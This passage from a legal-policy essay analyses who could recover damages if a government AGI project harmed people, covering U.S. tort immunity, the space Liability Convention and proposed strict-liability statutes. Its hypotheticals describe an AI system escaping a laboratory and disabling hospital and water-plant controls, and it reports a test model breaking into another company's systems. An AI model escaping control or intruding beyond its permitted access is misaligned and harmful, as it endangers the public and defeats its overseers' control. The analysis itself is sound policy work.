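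Parliament did so in the *Crown Proceedings (Armed Forces) Act 1987*, but only for acts committed on or after May 15, 1987. A sailor who breathed asbestos on a warship in 1960 and fell ill in 2000 could therefore still lose under the old rule. Ministers can revive section 10 during an imminent national danger, a great emergency or warlike operations abroad. A revival can't apply to earlier acts, and either house of Parliament can annul it.

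The reform let British service members sue on the same terms as other people, which usually means proving negligence. It also shows that a government can let soldiers sue again while keeping the power to bar their suits in a crisis.

### Falling satellites

States accept liability without fault most clearly in the Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (1972). A state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If the object damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* explains the difference by noting that people on the ground never agreed to take the risk.

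The term "launching state" also covers a country that pays for a launch or provides the territory or launch site, so several countries can owe compensation for the same accident. Compensation has no cap and should restore the victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage. A country can reduce what it owes by proving that the claimant's side was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage, but not if the launching state's own activity broke international law.

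The limits are mainly about who can claim and how:

- **States only:** A victim's government makes the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. Victims may instead sue in the launching state's courts, if those courts will hear them.
- **Nationals:** The Convention does not cover the launching state's own nationals, or foreigners who take part in the launch or whom that state has invited to watch nearby.
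- **Enforcement:** If the governments can't agree within a year, either can ask for a three-member commission. Its decision binds them only if they have both agreed that it will; otherwise it is a recommendation.

Suppose a federal agency takes every precaution when it launches a rocket, but debris still kills an American in Reno and a Canadian in Vancouver. Canada can demand compensation for the Canadian's family without proving fault. The American's family has to sue under the FTCA and prove that a federal employee was careless. The foreign family is therefore better off, the opposite of the earlier example of the escaped computer program.

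American officials seem to have taken this obligation seriously. In July 1979, shortly before the space station Skylab fell to Earth, NASA's general counsel said the United States would pay anyone who could show that Skylab had caused their damage (Schwartz and Berlin, *After the Fall*, 1982). Pieces landed in the Australian desert, but nobody reported harm and Australia made no claim.

### Cosmos 954

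According to Orbital Radar, the only formal claim so far under the Convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over Canada on January 24, 1978, and dropped debris on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that the Soviet government gave no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor. All but two of the fragments searchers found were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill, although the Soviet ambassador had said that there should be no sizeable hazard.

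Canadian and American teams searched until October. They recovered only about 0.1 percent of the satellite's power source, according to *COSMOS 954*, a Health Canada page. The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which excluded the cost of American help and what Canada would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway.

On April 2, 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half the claim and about a fifth of the full cost. The protocol, which UNOOSA reproduces in *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* (1981), describes the payment as "in full and final settlement" of everything connected with the satellite. Canada gave up the right it had reserved to claim for damage discovered later. Schwartz and Berlin note that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

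Strict liability helped Canada more with proof than with payment. Canada did not have to show why the satellite had failed, which would have required evidence that only the Soviet Union had. But nobody had been hurt, and the Convention defines damage as death, injury to health, or loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged its property by making part of its territory unfit for use. No commission ever ruled on that argument, so Canada may have accepted less than it claimed because of doubt about the cleanup costs, because both governments wanted to end the dispute, or because there was no binding way to collect more.

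Canada had anticipated some of these problems. When the UN General Assembly approved the Convention in 1971, Canada was one of four countries that abstained, because it was concerned about compensation and how to settle disputes.

### Other dangers that cross borders

Canada also argued that absolute liability for very risky activities had become a general principle of international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took a narrower view in its commentary on the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), observing that states had accepted such liability "essentially in the case of outer space activities."

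For other hazardous activities, the Commission recommended that countries make the operator, meaning whoever controls the activity, pay for serious cross-border harm without proof of fault (Centre for International Law, *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss*). It also recommended that operators carry insurance or another financial guarantee, that the country where the activity takes place ensure more money is available if that is not enough, and that foreign victims have remedies at least as good as those of local victims. The FTCA's foreign-country exception is hard to reconcile with that last recommendation.

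The International Law Commission wrote these principles as a non-binding declaration and did not try to decide which parts were already law. The principles cover only harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences," which plainly includes an explosion but might not include a computer program that spreads to another country.

States have a binding duty to take care to prevent serious harm across their borders. They should authorize hazardous activities in advance, assess the risks to their neighbors and monitor the effects. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for the breach, but the duty does not require a state to pay for an accident that happens despite proper care.

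The older *Trail Smelter* arbitration is weak authority for making a careful state pay. The tribunal held Canada liable for damage that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had done to crops in Washington State, and declared that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. But the two governments had asked the tribunal, by treaty, for a solution "just to all parties concerned," and Schwartz and Berlin point out that the tribunal relied on American cases about stopping pollution, not about paying for past accidents. So far, states have accepted liability without fault only for particular kinds of danger and within limits set by a treaty, a statute or their own courts.

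## What could victims of a government AGI project recover today?

If a federal AGI project injured people despite taking reasonable care, nearly all of them would lose a suit against the United States under current law. Some could recover if project staff had broken a mandatory safety rule, and more could if a private company had been running the project. The government had not publicly started such a project by early December 2026, so several of these conclusions are inferred from cases about fertilizer, floods and a kidnapping.

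### Proposals for a government project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quotes this recommendation and considers how such a project could reduce its risks, without taking a position on whether one is likely or wise.

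Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project," but that this did not seem "super likely on current trajectory" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He was taking questions on February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the military's classified networks.

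Some politicians would rather have the public own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would give the public a 50 percent share in the leading AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would pay the tax in newly issued stock, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which criticizes the bill. A public commission would use the votes attached to that stock to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but President Trump also suggested that month that "pieces could be given to the American public," and OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund.

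Others want more direct government control. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes calls for public management of computing, electricity and some AI models, with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates electricity, as a precedent. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants a full government takeover of AI companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. The bill would also create a federal department to approve advanced systems before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) described it. Because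 the department would regulate AI rather than build it, people harmed by a system it had carelessly approved would face the same obstacles as the families in *Varig*, who blamed federal inspectors for approving two aircraft.

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force," according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is a task force for "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government," in the words of Trump's announcement, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reproduces. It will not work as a research laboratory, and it has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

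The Justice Department announced a separate task force in November, but its job is to coordinate law enforcement, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On December 3, administration officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027. These arrangements leave private companies to build AI.

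### How the legal form changes liability

If federal employees run an AGI laboratory, victims have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act and get past its exceptions. But the Energy Department owns most of its national laboratories and hires contractors to run them. If a contractor ran the AGI laboratory, victims could sue the contractor under state law, and the contractor defense would protect the contractor only where the government had directed the conduct they sued over.

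The government could also order a private company to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept defense contracts and to control the supply of computing power. This could shut down rival projects without nationalizing any company, though she notes that people dispute whether it would work.

Section 707 of that Act protects a company from liability for damages caused by complying with such an order. A company ordered to finish a model by a certain date would probably still be liable if it skipped safety tests to save time, because nobody ordered it to skip them. The company would argue that the deadline left no time for tests. It is also unclear how far section 707 covers injuries to bystanders, as opposed to losses to customers whose orders the company had to postpone.

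If the government only owns shares, the company remains liable under state law, including under any strict liability rule. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, so victims could not collect from the Treasury what the company could not pay. Under Sanders's first bill, the public would bear part of a large judgment because its shares would lose value. But the bill would forbid using the fund to bail out an AI company, so victims could not count on it to rescue a company that their claims had bankrupted. They might try to sue the United States over how the commission voted its shares, but a vote on how much risk to accept is the kind of policy choice the discretionary-function exception protects.

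A government corporation could be much easier to sue than an agency. Congress often gives such corporations the power to "sue and be sued," as it did the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), TVA workers were raising a power line that had fallen into the Tennessee River when Gary Thacker's boat came past at high speed. The line seriously injured him and killed his passenger. Lower courts dismissed his negligence suit because they thought the TVA's discretionary choices had the same protection as an agency's.

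The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Kagan pointed out that Congress had excluded the TVA's activities from the FTCA, so the FTCA's exceptions did not apply, and that the TVA's own statute contained no similar exception. The TVA is liable as a private company would be for commercial work, such as supplying power. It is immune only when it uses governmental powers, such as condemning land, and the suit would gravely interfere with a governmental function.

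A similar corporation that sold access to AI models could therefore face strict liability wherever state law imposed it on private companies. This is an inference from *Thacker*, which was a negligence case. The proposals Kim describes also cover AI for codebreaking and national defense, which a court would be more likely to treat as governmental.

A clause allowing an AGI corporation to "sue and be sued" would not by itself free negligence claims from the usual exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA). For most federal corporations, the FTCA is the only route for the kinds of tort claim it covers, whatever their own statutes provide. Congress would also have to exclude the AGI corporation from the FTCA, as it did with the Tennessee Valley Authority.

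Strict liability claims might succeed where negligence claims fail if the defendant is a government corporation whose statute lets it "sue and be sued." In *FDIC v. Meyer* (1994), the Supreme Court held that such a clause removed an agency's immunity from a constitutional claim because the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) did not cover that kind of claim, though the claimant lost on other grounds. *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) held that the FTCA does not cover strict liability claims either, so a victim could argue that the clause allows them too. But judges may resist a reading that makes a corporation easier to sue when it was careful than when it was negligent.

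### Five victims of one accident

Suppose a civilian federal agency runs an AGI laboratory in Ohio with its own employees. Its system gets onto the internet and disables hospital equipment in Ohio and Ontario. It also shuts down the controls at a private water plant in Ohio, and the pumps burn out. Five victims want compensation:

- the widow of a patient who died in an Ohio hospital
- the company that owns the water plant
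- an airman on active duty, injured during surgery at an Air Force hospital in Ohio
- a Canadian patient left with brain damage in Ontario
- an Ohio bottling company that had no water for two weeks and lost sales, but suffered no physical damage

The likely results depend on what went wrong and who ran the laboratory:

| Victim | Careful agency | Agency staff broke a safety rule | Company staff broke the same rule |
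|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | Loses (settled) | Can recover if she proves negligence and causation (settled rule, uncertain proof) | Same, against the company (mostly settled) |
| Plant owner | Loses in tort (settled) and probably under the Fifth Amendment (inference) | Same as the widow, for the damaged plant | Same as the widow, for the damaged plant |
| Airman | Cannot sue; receives benefits (settled) | Cannot sue; receives benefits (settled) | Can sue the company (mostly settled) |
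| Canadian patient | Cannot sue in the United States (close to settled); weak claim in Ontario (inference) | Cannot sue in the United States; better claim in Ontario (inference) | Can sue the company (mostly settled) |
| Bottling company | Loses (settled in most states) | Loses | Loses |

### If everyone was careful

In the first version, the staff follow every rule, but the system escapes through a flaw that no sensible expert would have found. The widow loses because no federal employee did anything negligent or wrongful, and *Laird* rules out liability without fault.

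She might argue that the system itself acted wrongfully when it broke into the hospital's network. No court has decided this point, but her argument would probably fail. The FTCA covers the wrongs of government employees, and its definition of an employee refers to people. She would instead have to identify a person whose carelessness let the system break in.

The widow could also ask the judge to infer carelessness from the accident itself, as the owner of the bombed fishing boat did. But nobody has enough experience with AGI laboratories to say that escapes rarely happen when people are careful. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers, which would help the government explain the accident without admitting fault. She might still have a claim against the hospital if it lacked ordinary backup equipment.

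The plant's owner loses in tort for the same reason, so it would try a takings claim. The Fifth Amendment protects equipment as well as land, and the Supreme Court applied it to farmers' raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Burned-out pumps are also physical damage, even though software caused it. But other facts count against the claim: the agency neither intended the damage nor had reason to expect it, the damage happened once, and the agency gained nothing from it. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court also said that an isolated physical invasion is usually a tort rather than a taking, unless the government had claimed a right to enter.

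The owner would therefore probably lose even if a court accepted that code can invade a machine, which is an open question under the Fifth Amendment. The claim would be much stronger if the agency had deliberately run its system on the plant's computers for a year because it needed the computing power. That would resemble requisitioning a warehouse, and the claim would not depend on how careful the staff had been.

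The Feres doctrine limits the airman to disability benefits because he was on active duty and receiving military medical care. If he had been on leave and in the same civilian hospital as the widow's husband, he could argue that his injury was not incident to service, as the brothers hit by an Army truck did in *Brooks*. But he would still lose, for the same reason as the widow.

Under *Sosa*, the foreign-country exception bars the Canadian patient's claim even though the code came from Ohio. The answer is less clear when the harm is not physical. If the system had erased the hospital's records from a server in Virginia, the hospital would argue that its injury happened in Virginia, while the government would point to the disruption in Ontario. *Sosa* does not resolve this, because its claimant was physically seized in Mexico.

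Canada's exception to state immunity should let the patient sue in Ontario, but winning there without proof of fault would be hard. In *Smith v. Inco Ltd.* (2011), Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected strict liability based only on an activity being extremely hazardous. Even with a judgment, the patient might be unable to collect from the United States. Canada could raise the matter diplomatically, but no treaty like the space liability convention covers software.

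The bottling company loses because most states do not allow a negligence claim for lost income alone. In *Stevenson v. East Ohio Gas Co.* (1946), an Ohio appeals court applied this rule to a worker who sued for wages he lost when a gas explosion in Cleveland kept him from his job. The usual reason is that one accident can interrupt thousands of businesses, and no defendant could pay them all. That reason applies strongly to an AI system that can disrupt many places at once, but under the rule, much of the economic harm from such an accident would fall on people with no claim.

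If the Air Force ran the laboratory, the widow and the plant's owner could seek payment under the Military Claims Act without proving negligence, and the Canadian patient could try the Foreign Claims Act. But military regulations have generally described the "noncombat activities" covered by these acts as essentially military ones with little parallel in civilian life. That description fits a supersonic training flight better than a laboratory that trains AI models much as private companies do.

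### If staff broke a safety rule

Suppose the laboratory's manual requires a test of the system's hacking ability whenever its effective compute doubles. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The staff skip a test, and the system escapes.

Under *Berkovitz*, the discretionary-function exception no longer protects the agency, because its employees were required to run the test. The widow still has to prove that skipping it was negligent and that the test would have led someone to stop the system in time. The second point could be hard to prove if researchers do not know how reliable such tests are.

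The widow also has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Like the shipping line in the Texas City litigation, the government might argue that its staff could have foreseen a lesser harm, such as stolen data, but not failed ventilators. That argument looks weak when the test was meant to find out whether the system could break into other people's networks. If she wins, Ohio's constitution forbids a cap on damages for a death.

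The plant's owner can bring the same kind of claim for its pumps. If anything, its takings claim is weaker, because the agency had not authorized anyone to skip the test. The airman and the Canadian patient still can't sue in the United States, though the Canadian could now allege negligence in Ontario. The bottling company still loses because it can't recover for lost income alone, even if it proves carelessness.

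The widow's case therefore depends on how the agency wrote its manual. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project define exactly which dangerous capabilities staff must report and how they must test for them. She also recommends reports each time effective compute grows by a set amount, citing as models OpenAI's threshold of twofold growth, Anthropic's of fourfold and Google DeepMind's of sixfold. An agency that followed her advice would give victims specific rules to rely on.

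Some of her other proposals would help victims less. She suggests checkpoints where the project must make a positive case that it is safe to continue. An agency that skipped a mandatory checkpoint would have broken a rule. But if officials held the review and accepted a weak safety case, a court would probably treat their decision as a policy judgment, because it required weighing danger against delay.

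The companies' new internal controls would not bind a federal laboratory unless the agency adopted them as its own policy. If the agency classified its manual, victims might never learn that anyone had skipped a test.

### If a company ran the laboratory

If a private company runs the laboratory for the agency and its staff skip the same test, the widow and the plant's owner can sue the company for negligence under Ohio law. The contractor defense should not protect the company, because the government had told it to run the test.

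The airman can sue too, as the soldier in *Hencely* could, because the Feres doctrine does not protect contractors. The Canadian patient can sue in Ohio because the foreign-country exception does not apply to companies. The contractor might ask the judge to send the case to Ontario, which American courts do more readily when the plaintiff is foreign. The bottling company would still recover nothing.

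The outcome is hardest to predict if the company ran every test and was as careful as the agency in the first example. The victims would then need strict liability and would have to persuade a court that developing AGI is an abnormally dangerous activity. It seems to fit, since a laboratory may lose control of its system despite its best efforts. The company would reply that judges developed the rule for physical hazards such as blasting, and that writing and running software is too common to count.

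The victims have the better analogy if the system can cause a disaster that no amount of care would prevent. But they would be asking an Ohio judge to extend an old rule to a new technology, and they might have to overcome *Yearsley* if the government ordered the company to build the system. The airman and the Canadian patient could make the same argument, although the Canadian might have to do so under Ontario's stricter law.

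Victims who won a lawsuit might still not be paid. A company that disabled hospitals in two countries could owe more than it owns, and the government would have to reimburse it only if it had agreed to do so. If the company worked at an Energy Department laboratory, the Price-Anderson Act would require the department to cover its liability for a nuclear accident, such as a plutonium release, but not for the release of a dangerous AI system.

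## Should a law creating such a project accept strict liability?

If Congress creates a government AGI project, it should probably accept strict liability, at least for deaths, injuries and property damage that the project's systems cause outside the laboratory. The best reason is fairness to the victims, since the government would be taking the risk on behalf of the whole country. Having to pay damages might not make the officials in charge more careful, so the project would also need safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

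### Who has proposed strict liability for AI?

Most proposals for strict AI liability are about companies. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes combining strict liability with wider use of punitive damages. Punitive damages would make little sense against a federal project, because taxpayers would pay them.

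Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, relies on a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. Porcaro argues that precautions cannot fully remove this kind of risk, and risk that remains despite precautions is the usual reason for strict liability. He mentions that governments are also experimenting with AI agents, but he does not discuss suing a government over its own system.

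In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. A developer would face only fault-based liability if it convinced an agency or accredited auditor that its system lacked one of these traits or was safe and controllable. He presents this as a way to change companies' incentives. He would also rather have governments control computing power than take over the most powerful AI systems.

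*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) models its proposal on nuclear power. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The government would cover losses that nobody can insure.

In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) is pessimistic about liability for government projects. He notes that immunity protects many governments by default, and he expects many bills to keep exempting them. He thinks that even if a government waived its immunity, liability would be a weak tool after it nationalized the major AI laboratories, because officials respond more to politics than to money.

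Legislators have also concentrated on private companies. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2025 Senate bill, the AI-LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI developers under rules like those for defective products, and a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. It does not describe any of the listed bills or laws as covering the government's own AI.

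### Why the public should pay

The whole country would share the benefits of a successful government project, such as a military advantage or new medicines. The loss-spreading argument that Stewart took from *Rayonier* also applies, because $40 billion of losses divided equally among about 340 million Americans would be roughly $118 each.

Rosenthal objects in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* that taxpayers did nothing wrong either. He points out that shareholders can lose only what they invested, while legislators can keep taxing the public to pay damages, or cut services that people depend on. This is a good objection to blaming taxpayers, but strict liability does not require blame. Innocent people will bear the loss under any rule, and taxpayers outnumber the victims and share in the project's benefits.

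Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, calls the usual moral arguments for compensation "at best contestable and incomplete." A skeptic could ask why a family should receive more when an AI system destroys its livelihood than when a tornado does. Officials chose to create the AI risk, unlike the risk of a tornado, but this difference may not persuade someone who thinks public aid should depend only on need.

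A government project should also not be exempt from a liability rule that applies to private developers. Suppose Congress made AI companies strictly liable and then moved one company's laboratory into a federal agency. The same staff could train the same model on the same computers, but the laboratory's neighbors would lose their right to compensation.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for companies is also weaker for a government. A company would pay for all the harm its model caused but collect only part of the benefit to society, so it might hold back useful tools, such as software that defends computer networks. A government is supposed to count benefits to everyone, and if it does, liability gives it less reason than a company would have to hold back such tools.

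### Would damages make officials more careful?

If a company can prevent $10 million of expected damage by spending $6 million, strict liability gives it a reason to spend the money. Levinson doubts that this reasoning works for governments, because they respond to political incentives, not market ones. An agency does not keep a profit, and its officials do not pay the judgment. His article is about constitutional claims, but the same objection applies to torts.

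Rosenthal accepts that governments respond to politics but thinks that paying damages hurts elected officials politically. They want to spend money on things that will win votes, and every judgment leaves less for that, so they have a reason to prevent accidents. He points out that legislatures keep passing immunity statutes, which they would have little reason to do if judgments did them no harm. The statutes show that legislators dislike paying damages, but are weaker evidence that damages lead them to improve safety, since in these cases they limited the right to sue instead.

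A federal project would face even less pressure, because the Judgment Fund normally pays tort judgments instead of the agency's own budget. Congress could change this by requiring the project to set money aside each year according to its risk. Suppose outside experts put the yearly chance of a $40 billion accident at 1 in 200. The expected loss would be $200 million a year, and the project would have to budget that amount. If a safer design cut the chance to 1 in 400, that amount would fall to $100 million.

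Nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, and an estimate by the project's own staff would be suspect. Trout expects private insurers, who would have too few past accidents to rely on statistics, to deal with a similar problem by studying how an accident could happen and monitoring developers. Someone independent of the project, with access to its secrets, would have to do the same work. Even a rough estimate would at least make legislators discuss the risk when they voted on the project's funding.

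Rosenthal still finds the case for ordinary tort liability against governments weak. He thinks voters often give officials enough reason to prevent accidents, and he supports damage caps and immunity for discretionary decisions. But his argument fits a classified AGI project poorly, because voters would notice if hospitals failed but might never hear about the skipped tests and near misses that came before.

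### Courts, secrets and ruinous losses

Rosenthal also worries that courts are bad at judging how governments divide money among competing needs. A judge in an AGI case might have to decide whether the project should have delayed training to run more tests while a rival country caught up. This is a serious objection to negligence suits over such choices, but strict liability largely avoids it, as Stewart argued in *Laird*.

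Secrets are harder to protect, because a victim may need the system's logs to prove that it caused the harm. Even an admission that the system entered a hospital's network could reveal its capabilities to a rival. Ramakrishnan adds that both negligence and strict liability give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose dangers, because their findings may help the people who sue them. Federal officials could face the same temptation, and they can classify the findings.

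He also points out that a company has little extra reason to avoid losses far larger than everything it owns. A company that already expects to go bankrupt may take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. This is partly an argument for waiving federal immunity rather than relying on suits against contractors, since the Treasury can pay more. But some losses would be too large even for the Treasury, and if an AI system killed nearly everyone, there would be almost nobody left to compensate.

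For these reasons, Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to have the legal power to check, before harm occurs, how developers investigate and reduce risks. In 2024 he suggested relying on tort law because regulation might be premature, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued against an article in which Ramakrishnan and two colleagues gave liability a secondary role.

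They have less to disagree about when the developer is a government, since Weil himself expects liability to do little there. He thinks governments' use of AI will probably require other safeguards, such as "law-following AI" (systems designed to obey the law). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies. An outside regulator with the power to stop a training run would probably prevent more harm than the prospect of damages.

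Ramakrishnan says he focuses on preventing harm and preserving AI's benefits, and mostly sets aside what defendants owe the people they injure, so his argument is not a reason to leave victims unpaid. Congress can require safety checks and still compensate people when the checks fail.

### Drafting the statute

The statute creating the project should include its own duty to pay for death, injury and property damage that the project's AI systems cause, whether or not an employee was at fault. Waiving the FTCA's fault requirement would not be enough, because the FTCA borrows state tort law, and a state might not treat AGI development as abnormally dangerous. A separate duty would also cover harmful acts by the software itself, which the FTCA probably does not.

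A more cautious Congress could keep the fault requirement but adopt a rule Ramakrishnan proposes for private developers. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime for a person, a court could infer carelessness without further evidence. This would help victims when nobody can explain an accident, but they could still lose if the government showed it had been careful.

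The statute would also have to specify which uses of a model it covers. Thieves might steal the model and use it against a power grid, or a hospital might misuse a released version. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm by third parties. Congress could go further and make the government pay for harm after any theft, since the project chose to create the model and controls how well it is guarded. Negligence may be a better standard for ordinary use of a released model, because strict liability might discourage officials from releasing useful models.

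Congress would need to state expressly that the discretionary-function exception does not apply, because decisions about how to train and test a model usually involve policy. It should also remove the intentional-tort exception, in case the government invoked it when a system deceived someone. Congress could keep the combatant-activities exception for the use of AI against an enemy, but should specify that a laboratory accident during a war does not count as combat.

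None of these changes would let service members sue, because the Feres doctrine separately bars their claims. The statute would have to expressly cover them, along with federal employees whose only remedy is workers' compensation, and subtract their benefits from any award. If Congress feared that lawsuits would harm military discipline, it could send these claims to an administrator, who would decide only what caused the injury and how much to pay.

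Foreign victims would need a similar provision, since the foreign-country exception would otherwise exclude them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that cross-border AI claims raise disputes about which court can hear them and whose law applies, and that countries differ in what they compensate. A single federal claims process could avoid many of these problems by applying the same rules to everyone. If legislators don't want to spend American taxes on foreigners, they could let foreign governments bring the claims, as under the space treaty, or cover only countries that promise Americans the same treatment.

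The government would hold most of the evidence about causation. Tran describes European reforms that address this imbalance by presuming certain facts in the victim's favor unless the developer disproves them. For an AGI project, a victim might have to show that the system had reached a network and could have caused that kind of damage. The government would then have to prove that something else caused it.

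If the government refused to show its logs even to a judge in private, the presumption would stand, and the government could keep the logs secret by paying the claim. The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *Reynolds*, but the Court was applying a statute that said nothing about withheld evidence. Congress could probably set different terms for a new waiver.

A law accepting strict liability also needs funding, because the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate money before the Treasury can spend it. Rosenthal describes *District of Columbia v. Eslin* (1901), in which Congress forbade payment of several judgments while the cases were on appeal, and the Supreme Court held that no court could enforce them. Annual deposits would help because victims would not depend on a new vote after the accident. A later Congress might still take the money back, but it would have to do so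 openly.

Victims should be able to apply to an administrator outside the agency that runs the project, and then to a federal judge if they disagree with the decision. Claimants under the Military Claims Act generally have neither. The administrator should also be able to make payments for medical care and housing before anyone knows the total loss.

If companies do some of the work, Congress has to decide whether victims can sue them too. Trout would make one party exclusively liable, which reduces litigation and makes the risk easier to insure. For a federal project, that could mean every claim goes to the government. The government should then be able to recover money from a contractor whose gross negligence caused the accident, or contractors would have little financial reason to be careful. If victims could still sue the companies, many companies would probably demand indemnity before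 joining the project.

Finally, the statute has to address businesses that lose income but suffer no physical damage, such as a bottling company without water. Porcaro acknowledges that strict liability has traditionally depended on a risk of physical harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow more negligence claims for economic loss when an AI model does something like fraud, but the victims in such a case are easier to identify than everyone who loses money when a city's water stops. Congress could exclude purely economic losses, or pay them only after compensating people for injuries and property damage.

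### Three designs compared

Congress could accept full liability in court, create a no-fault fund with a limit, or leave the law alone and consider a relief act after an accident. The table shows how each design could work.

| Issue | Full waiver | Capped no-fault fund | Present law, then perhaps a relief act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without fault | Government pays | Fund pays | No tort claim against the government; Congress may pay later |
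| FTCA exceptions | Off, except for real combat | Do not apply to fund claims | Apply unless Congress removes them |
| Service members | Can sue; benefits deducted | Can claim; benefits deducted | Cannot sue; receive benefits |
| Foreigners injured abroad | Can sue | Can claim directly or through their governments | Cannot sue the United States in its own courts |
| Causation | Presumption in court | Simpler presumption, with set criteria | Victim must prove it, unless an act eases the rule |
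| Classified evidence | Presumption stands if the government withholds logs | Administrator examines logs in private | Government can withhold secrets |
| Limit and funding | No cap; Treasury pays | Fixed cap; yearly deposits | Judgment Fund for successful suits; Congress sets relief afterward |
| Who decides | Agency first, then a federal judge | Independent administrator, then a federal judge | Courts, then whoever Congress chooses |
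| Contractors | Government covers them, except for gross negligence | Fund replaces suits against them, except for gross negligence | Victims can sue them; indemnity depends on the contract |
| Lost income alone | Excluded unless Congress adds it | Last in line, if covered | Usually excluded; an act can include it |

The full waiver is fairest to victims, but it could be slow if thousands of people had to go to court, and Congress may be unwilling to accept unlimited liability. A fund would be easier to administer and would let legislators know the maximum cost in advance. Present law costs the least until an accident happens, and it lets Congress fit relief to the disaster, but victims would have to wait for Congress to vote on relief, which it might never do.

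### $40 billion of losses and a $15 billion fund

Suppose the project's system escapes through no one's fault and causes $40 billion of losses: $12 billion for deaths and injuries, $18 billion for damaged property, and $10 billion for income lost without any injury or property damage. Congress has created a $15 billion fund open to claims for all three kinds of loss.

If the fund pays everyone the same share, each victim receives 37.5 cents per dollar claimed. A widow with a $2 million claim receives $750,000, and a water company with $80 million of damage receives $30 million. Limiting payments does not reduce the harm, as Kierans and colleagues point out about the cap on nuclear liability, so victims and their insurers bear the other $25 billion.

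If the law instead puts deaths and injuries first, the fund pays those $12 billion of claims in full, and the widow receives her $2 million. That leaves $3 billion for $18 billion of property damage, or about 17 cents per dollar, so the water company receives about $13.3 million. Businesses that lost only income receive nothing. This order seems a better use of limited money, because companies can insure their equipment more easily than a family can replace a parent's income and care.

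Under a full waiver that followed the usual rule on economic loss, the Treasury would pay $30 billion and businesses would bear the remaining $10 billion. If Congress also covered lost income, the Treasury would pay the full $40 billion. Under present law, victims would bear the entire loss unless Congress passed a relief act or they could recover from someone else.

Congress could reduce the fund's shortfall without promising unlimited payment. It could guarantee full compensation for deaths and injuries, even above $15 billion, and limit only payments for property and lost income. In this example, the guarantee would cost nothing extra, because the fund already covers the injuries. If injury claims came to $20 billion, the Treasury would have to add $5 billion, and Congress could decide later whether to pay other claims.
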